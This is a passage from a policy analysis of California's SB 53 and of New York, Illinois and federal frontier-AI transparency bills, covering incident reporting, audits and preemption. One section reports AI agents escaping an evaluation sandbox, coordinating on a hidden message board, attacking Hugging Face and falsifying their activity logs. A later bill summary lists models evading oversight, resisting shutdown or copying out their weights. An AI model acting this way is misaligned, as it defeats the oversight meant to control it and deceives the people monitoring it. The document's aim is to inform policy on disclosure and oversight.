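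SB 53 does not require a company to report the theft of its best model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, unless somebody was hurt. The bill still covered every such theft in July 2025.

### What companies publish and file

Apart from the public, the main recipient of disclosures under SB 53 is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

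| Duty | Who has it | Trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Standing duty, with a yearly review | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, in confidence |
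| Incident report | All frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Cal OES within 15 days |
| Emergency notice | All frontier developers | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours |

The safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. The law sets no standard for any of them. A company has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The July version of the bill required it to do so "in specific detail", but the enacted law does not.

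SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it writes, which turns its voluntary promises into legal duties. But the company can change the framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and nothing in the text requires it to publish before acting on the change. A company could apparently relax a rule, release a model the next day, and publish its justification weeks later.

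All frontier developers must include basic facts in the transparency report, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in an ordinary system card and publish it at the moment of release, so outsiders get no time to read it beforehand. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as release.

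Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. The framework limits this loophole a little, because it has to cover internal risks and the company has to follow it. A developer that skipped the quarterly assessments it had promised would break the law, but one that had promised assessments "where appropriate" might not. This summary is likely to be the only document the state receives under the law about a model used only internally, and its value depends on how much the company chose to examine.

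Incident reports can be very short. The form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A company that learns more afterward may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code must update theirs. Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal. Officials must review the companies' reports and may review the public's.

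Cal OES can also accept compliance with a federal incident rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

### False and misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers statements of any kind, including blog posts and interviews as well as filings.

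The ban on false statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. It also does little about silence, since a company that never tested for a danger makes no false statement by not mentioning it.

### Redactions and secrecy

A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Under SB 1047 the attorney general could have requested unredacted copies. SB 53 gives no official an express right to see them, so the attorney general would have to use general powers of investigation.

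Reports to the state are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request government documents. Officials may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) noted that even lawmakers may receive redacted versions.

The rules for internal-use summaries are stricter. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the clause that lets officials share reports doesn't mention them. Cal OES therefore seems unable to pass on the document most likely to describe a company's strongest unreleased model, even though federal agencies have much more expertise in assessing it.

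### Whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer accused of wrongdoing is not shown the accusation.

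If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that whistleblowing contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This high standard of proof makes the protection valuable to the employees it covers.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the training team who noticed something alarming would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The July version had also protected contractors, including the outside firms that assess catastrophic risk. Those evaluators are often the only outsiders who see an unreleased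 model, so dropping them weakened one of the few ways to check a company's account.

### Penalties

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or file a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that makes a prohibited statement. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.02% of revenue, while the EU AI Act would allow a fine of up to $150 million. The law does not specify how to count violations, so the attorney general could argue that a long failure amounts to several.

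The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What came out of the bill

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in a second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, 2025, and explained that they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

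| Subject | Earlier in 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments from internal use | Published on the company's website | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
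| Updating who is covered | The attorney general, by regulation | The Legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology |

One amendment instead broadened the bill by lowering the number of casualties that makes a risk catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the amended bill in September, while Anthropic supported it.

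The loss of published internal-use assessments matters most for learning what models can do. Outside researchers could have compared companies' assessments and noticed which dangers a company had left out, but now Cal OES has to do that alone. Audits would have been a useful check on the frameworks, though a requirement starting in 2030 would have come very late for a technology that changes this quickly.

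### OpenAI and the Midas Project

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by risk. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

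OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, the model had not shown long-range autonomy, though the company had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

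Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the same documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

The law's good-faith exemption might not help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements but not the duty to follow one's own framework. OpenAI could still argue that it followed the framework as intended. If the clarification was instead a material change, the company had to publish it as one, with a justification. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release is publicly known.

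Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The complaint was possible only because OpenAI had published both documents and the law made one of them binding. In that respect SB 53 worked as its drafters had hoped. But developers also learned from the dispute that loose wording is useful, since a company could avoid similar complaints by writing a vaguer framework and still comply with the law.

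### The hack that went unreported

The law's incident rules got their first serious test in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. The state never received a mandatory report, and the two companies told the public what had happened.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained this partly by an exclusion for safety evaluations. That exclusion is narrower than the article implies, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They argue instead that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm at a level the hack did not reach. The fourth covers deception, but they doubted that the event demonstrated the required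 "materially increased catastrophic risk". They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

State officials agreed. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Evidence published later in August makes the question harder to decide. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a hidden message board, about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to conceal anything. Falsifying logs is clearly a way of deceiving a monitor, and an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the behaviors in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The damage was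 far below $1 billion, but the deception category covers deception that increases catastrophic risk, even if the harm has not happened. A court could reasonably have decided either way.

The company, not a court, first decides whether an event must be reported, often before anyone outside has the facts. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to judge whether an incident shows deception or greater danger, but the law requires a report only after someone has established those things. They recommend that companies report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if nobody is harmed.

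According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI proposed in August widening SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and having developers monitor them for conduct that could break through a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face hack, but not a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone else, or the theft of OpenAI's own weights.

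### Subpoenas instead of reports

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the hack in August. On September 29 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). SB 53 grants no subpoena power, so the subpoena had to rest on the office's general authority. The investigation could still lead to a case under SB 53, because even if OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, it had to follow its own framework, which must cover cybersecurity and the risks of internal use.

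Alabama's attorney general went further with an ordinary consumer protection law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes a 17-page subpoena with sixteen requests, almost none of which a complete SB 53 incident report would have answered. Two of the requests cover other incidents in which OpenAI's models used credentials on public services or broke into outside computers. But the subpoena came only after OpenAI had disclosed the hack.

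### How much can California verify?

Ten months into the law's first year, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a guide to putting it into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the California report's approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting for proof may expose society to serious harm. Making companies produce evidence now should help lawmakers write better rules later.

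The authors are well informed but not detached. One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the group that wrote the California report and has since joined Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

The argument for trusting companies is strong where the science is unsettled. California's legislators could not have written a good test for long-range autonomy into a statute in 2025, and OpenAI admitted in 2026 that it didn't have a definitive one either. A fixed list of tests would also have gone out of date as models reached the top scores on them.

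They also describe the approach as one that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but SB 53 does much less of this. Cal OES can read what companies send, but the law gives it no power to test a model, inspect records or require a company to answer follow-up questions. That leaves the ban on misleading statements, a narrow group of protected employees, and lawsuits by an attorney general who has to find the evidence some other way. METR and Redwood's investigation shows the limits of relying on access that a company grants voluntarily. Mission Local reported that the investigation covered only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. It also reported that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

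The state's trust in companies also has a drawback, because a company that looks harder for danger has more to disclose. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on risk assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them, companies have an incentive to do fewer or weaker ones. SB 53's internal-use summaries depend on assessments with no such minimum. A minimum standard could require every large developer to assess its most capable internal model for each listed catastrophic risk at least quarterly, and to report what it had not tested, while still leaving the methods to the company.

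Ziosi and co-authors accept that the law is not enough on its own. They think California must also strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI has supported the first of these by backing one California bill on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

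At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and a system card, but only Cal OES knows whether the confidential summaries have arrived and whether they contain anything useful.

### The reports due from January 2027

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must report to the Legislature and the governor every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, in anonymized and aggregated form. If officials apply the threshold as they did to the Hugging Face hack, the report may cover very few incidents. There are also so few frontier developers that a detailed description of any incident would identify the company. The report doesn't have to cover internal-use summaries. The attorney general must produce a similar annual report on warnings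 from covered employees.

The Department of Technology must recommend by the same date whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law. The law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

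## Newer state laws and federal proposals

New York and Illinois have passed laws modeled on California's, and members of Congress have proposed federal laws that would go further. Some of the federal proposals would also override state laws.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025. Legislators rewrote it in early 2026 to follow California's SB 53 closely, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

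New York requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them, renew it every year and pay fees, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). State officials will therefore have a list of the companies the law covers, while California officials have to work out for themselves which companies theirs covers. The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

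The Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026, and by October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed it as enacted. The law has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's. Its main addition is a yearly audit, in which an independent firm checks whether a large developer complies. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

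### What an audit adds

If a company promises in its framework to test its best internal model for hacking ability every three months, skipping a quarter would break the law in California, but officials would probably never find out unless an employee told them. An auditor who read the test records would notice the missed test. An auditor could also have helped settle the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI by reading what the company's staff wrote about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy before the model's release.

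But the auditor measures the company against a framework that the company wrote, so a company that promises little can pass easily. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, distinguishes between examining whether a company follows its framework and examining whether the framework is good enough. Illinois requires only the first kind of examination.

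A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a median gap of 49 days between a leading company's frontier releases in 2026. At that pace, a company would release about seven models between audits. Illinois officials will learn from audits how far to trust a company's earlier reports, but they will depend on the 72-hour reports to learn of a current danger.

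### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill in committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers mainly by spending. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. These criteria would cover some laboratories that California exempts because they sell little. A company with almost no sales would still avoid the heavier duties, however much it spent.

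The federal bill would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department, publish a framework and hire a yearly auditor, as in Illinois. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the company could forbid copying and note-taking. Every three months, developers would also have to send the department a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. SB 53 requires a summary only of "any" such assessment, but the federal bill omits that word and appears to require developers to carry out the assessment.

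The definition of a critical safety incident is much broader than California's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the definition's four triggers don't require harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours, since its models had left the environment meant to contain them.

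The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by the same two sponsors, counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. That would have covered Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats. The July bill omits this provision and the draft's section protecting whistleblowers.

The bill's penalties for false statements are narrower than those in California's SB 53, which bans false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. The bill penalizes developers only for false statements in the reports that accompany a model's release, a large developer's registration, and a very large developer's reports on its outside assessments. These penalties don't cover incident reports, but a false one would still fall under the general federal law against false statements.

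The bill's most informative provision applies only to very large developers. They would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private firm licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would examine internal use as well as released models, and report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. It would have seven days to report anything it learned that overturned an earlier favorable finding. The department would then have a source other than the developer, which SB 53 does not guarantee.

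The bill makes licensed verifiers (IVOs) immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This should attract firms to a business that barely exists, but it also removes much of the fear of being sued that makes auditors careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns against "a robust IVO market that enjoys immunity from its own negligent conduct." The group would allow limited protection only while government examiners do the same work.

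*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong, objects that officials could raise the compute threshold for coverage but never lower it. They may well need to lower it, because better training methods will let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

The bill would go beyond disclosure by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying a suspension would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

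### A bill on dangerous capabilities

H.R. 9477 would make discovering a capability a reason to report, which neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act does. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no other sponsor. His office argued in a press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the country had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong.

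Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers, using thresholds based on capability or other measures. A covered developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these things had happened:

- A model tried to evade oversight, deceive its testers, resist shutdown or get access it was not allowed.
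- Someone stole the model's weights or had a credible chance of doing so, or the model tried to copy them out.
- A model showed that it could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- A model showed, "when unprompted," that it could materially speed up or automate advanced AI research, in a way the developer believed could have serious security implications.
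- One of these events nearly caused serious harm, and only luck or some other outside circumstance prevented it.

The near-miss clause is valuable because a company can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident. The clause on AI research is much less useful than it looks. Engineers normally ask a model to write code or run experiments, so a company could argue that its model had never sped up research "unprompted", even if AI was doing most of the work.

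The bill also doesn't require any testing, so a developer that never tested its model's hacking ability might have nothing to report. Officials could make up for some of this with their investigative powers, which include demanding records, taking sworn testimony and issuing subpoenas. The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day of a violation.

In return, no federal, state or local government could use a report to regulate the company that filed it or bring an enforcement case against it, unless the company broke the reporting rules themselves. This is presumably meant to make companies candid, like the milder limit on use that OpenAI asked for in 2024. However, the bill also lets officials use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to security or public safety. That would seem to require regulating the company in some cases, so a court would probably have to decide which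 uses are allowed.

### The senators' bill

In September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced an AI transparency bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

The same four senators had earlier pressed companies about system cards. Their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Katie Britt, called these the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models." The comparison suggests an interest in informing the public, and the FTC suits that aim because its main work includes policing deceptive business practices. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from March, would also use the commission to make companies publish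 information about training data and algorithms. However, the commission has little experience judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Making companies disclose how AI builds AI

A company can publish honest test results for every model and still keep secret how much of its research is done by AI. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose this (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group had already described in its August blueprint how such a duty could work.

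The blueprint gives three reasons for treating automated research separately from other risks. First, faster research can speed up every other danger, including weapons and hacking, until new capabilities arrive faster than regulators can update their standards. Second, people supervise research less as AI does more of it, so it will be harder to introduce disclosure later. Third, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress or soon stalls, and the companies hold the evidence that could settle this and have reasons to keep it private.

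The duty would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The blueprint sets no revenue test, so a developer that meets these thresholds would be covered even if it sells nothing.

The proposed reporting schedule is modeled on securities law. American public companies file a financial report, the 10-Q, for each of the first three quarters of the year, and another form, the 8-K, within four business days of certain major events. AI developers would likewise report every quarter on the automation of their research, and report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

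Congress would set four broad categories of research work in the statute and leave the details to regulators. For each category, the company's filings would report the share of its computing power that goes to AI working autonomously. The company could add its own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. This is a good choice because records of computing use are much easier to audit than productivity estimates like the ones Anthropic has given, which outsiders cannot check.

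The company would also have to report how much of the AI's work people examine, and whether the supervision meets a test of meaningful oversight. The test asks:

- whether people can and do step in before the AI's work becomes part of wider research;
- whether the work arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each action properly;
- whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
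- whether the review process keeps people in control of decisions.

A hypothetical example shows why the total amount of work matters. In January, AI agents make 1,000 changes a week to a company's training code, and engineers check 300 of them. In March, the company starts using a stronger internal model, and the agents make 10,000 changes a week, of which engineers check 400. The share checked has fallen from 30% to 4%, and the number of unchecked changes has risen from 700 a week to 9,600. The company could truthfully tell the public that it had increased human review, but an official who saw the sampling rate would know that a much smaller share of the work was being checked. If the change in review was material, the company would have to report it within four business days, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

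A company would face no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, however alarming. It could be penalized for knowingly false statements and missing records, but would be protected if it found and corrected its own errors in good faith. Regulators could still use what they learned to tighten the company's reporting duties, judge whether it was following its framework, or write stricter standards. They could also examine the company's records themselves or send an accredited private verifier.

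One proposed figure, the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, doesn't measure the speed of research. If a company replaced its agents with a model twice as good and ran it on the same chips, the share would stay the same while research accelerated. Companies might also disagree about what counts as autonomous. An agent that works for ten hours and then waits for an engineer to click "approve" could be classified either way, and a company that wanted a low figure could add a few such approvals.

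"Material change" would also be hard to define. Courts have spent decades deciding which facts are material to an investor, but nobody has done this for AI research. The regulator could avoid much of the argument by setting a numerical threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the autonomous share of any category.

The comparison with securities law also fails because the AI filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries in one category (safety, evaluation and oversight) and an aggregated government report each year. Investors, analysts and journalists can check a public company's filings for mistakes. Confidentiality avoids the danger of spurring on rivals that Charnock and colleagues described, but it leaves all the checking to the regulator, which would need skilled staff.

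In August, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, urged Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research, and to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, at least $84 million a year.

Officials would learn more about research speed from the blueprint, even with its flaws, than from any of the bills. The FRONTIER Act doesn't list automated research among its catastrophic risks, and the word "unprompted" undermines the clause on the subject in Moran's bill. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a description but no figures. The table compares the two House bills with the blueprint's research filings.

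| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Research filings in the August blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for the biggest spenders | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Developers at or above 10^26 operations that spend at least $100 million a year on training |
| What does it ask for? | Frameworks, audits, risk summaries, incident reports | Reports on dangerous capabilities, misbehavior, thefts and near misses | Figures on autonomous research and human review |
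| What triggers it? | Release, an incident, or the passing of three months, six months or a year | Discovery | The end of a quarter, or a material change |
| Who receives the answer? | The Commerce Department, the public, and state attorneys general who opt in | The Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders | A federal regulator |
| What is the sanction? | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $2 million per violation per day | Penalties for knowing falsehoods and missing records, with no amount set |

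### One national standard or a federal floor

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law on the same subject. The June discussion draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would have suspended SB 53 in its first year and blocked the New York and Illinois laws before they took effect.

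The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The bill's text is less clear, because California could argue that the duties it imposed in 2025 are not new.

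Another problem is that preemption would apply on enactment, since the bill sets no later date. The Commerce Department, however, would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and companies would have a year to publish frameworks. If a court agreed that the clause covers existing state laws, companies could go for months without having to report an incident to anyone. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

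States would keep their general laws, so Alabama could still have sent OpenAI its consumer protection subpoena. They would also keep their rules on how people and businesses use AI, on protecting minors and on government purchases. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a September Senate draft would override state AI laws, and that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models.

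Supporters of a national standard argue that companies need one set of rules. In a press release, the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promised the largest developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". From January 2027, a company that had to report the same incident in all three states would file with three agencies under two deadlines. That is a small burden for a company that spends billions on training, though it would grow if twenty states had conflicting laws. A better argument is that the federal government employs people with classified knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons, expertise that California's emergency services office cannot easily match.

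Defenders of state laws reply that Congress should set a minimum and let states exceed it. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for this. They warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones, and wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

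The states have offered a way to avoid duplicate filings. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, all three state laws let companies comply through a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent, and Illinois also requires that standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. The August blueprint would apply the same principle nationally, so that federal compliance would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. This answers most of the paperwork argument while leaving states free to try new rules. State experiments have been useful so far. For example, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors cut its incident reporting deadline from 15 days, as in California, to 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois.

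In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also used the order to threaten some states' broadband funding and to single out laws that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Opponents of SB 53 could argue that it is such a law. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. The Senate had already voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

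### Powers Washington already has

Federal officials can already question AI companies under existing laws. The Defense Production Act remains in force at least until December 11. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act also lets the FTC order companies to file "annual or special" reports and answer specific questions about their business, conduct and practices, even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law.

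In principle, the commission could order every frontier developer to describe its unreleased models, test results and use of AI in research, and could repeat the order each year. Federal paperwork rules require an agency to get White House approval before putting the same questions to ten or more companies, but there are few enough frontier developers that the commission could stay below that number. A company that ignored an order would owe only several hundred dollars a day, so the stronger threat is a court order to comply. A willfully false report is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

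The commission has used section 6(b) on AI companies to study other subjects. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies how companion chatbots affect children. Its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 came closer to frontier capabilities, since they sought records about safety incidents. The commission issued them under its power to investigate possible violations, which it can use only when it suspects wrongdoing.

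Congress can also compel documents and testimony. A committee may issue a subpoena on any subject on which Congress could legislate, and in most House committees the chair can issue one alone. Subpoenas could go further than section 6(b) orders, because a committee can question engineers under oath and publish what it learns. Committees don't have to accept trade secrecy as a reason for refusing to comply, although they often negotiate over it.

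Enforcement is the weak point of congressional subpoenas. Refusing one is a crime with a maximum sentence of a year in prison, but the Justice Department, which the president's appointees run, decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company. Members of Congress have mostly questioned AI developers through letters and voluntary testimony. A committee chair with a subpoena would have a stronger means of getting answers than Representative Casar's office had.

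Officials who use section 6(b) orders or subpoenas still have to know what to ask. An ongoing reporting requirement, such as the blueprint's quarterly filing, would help them work that out.

### The administration and the next Congress

In October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force. Late that month, according to DiMolfetta, the task force was still shaping the government's relationship with developers. Creating the task force gave it no new power to compel answers, since only Congress can grant that. It would have to work through an agency that has such power, like the Commerce Department or the FTC.

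Until then, the administration's main requests to companies had been voluntary, such as the pre-release review under the June executive order. R&D World reports that a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the review covers. Selecting models by what they can do is more sensible than relying on compute alone, but because the test is classified, outsiders cannot tell which models qualify. Rocco, in *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who objected that a rulebook works only if people outside the companies know the rules. The group's August blueprint claims that the administration regularly prevents releases using unspecified criteria. If that is right, companies may be disclosing a great deal under pressure, with no law that defines what officials can ask for or how they can use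 the information.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The bills described here expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so their supporters will have to reintroduce any that Congress doesn't pass in December. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also released a framework on catastrophic AI risks in October, the same day a House Democrat proposed a draft to make it easier to sue developers.

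The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Later in November, Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation." A bargain is possible because the president wants to override state laws and many Democrats want stronger federal duties, and the FRONTIER Act already offers some of both.

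Committee subpoenas don't need the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings on AI and issue subpoenas, so Congress may question developers under oath well before it agrees on a disclosure law.

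## Models that are never released: what each law would reveal

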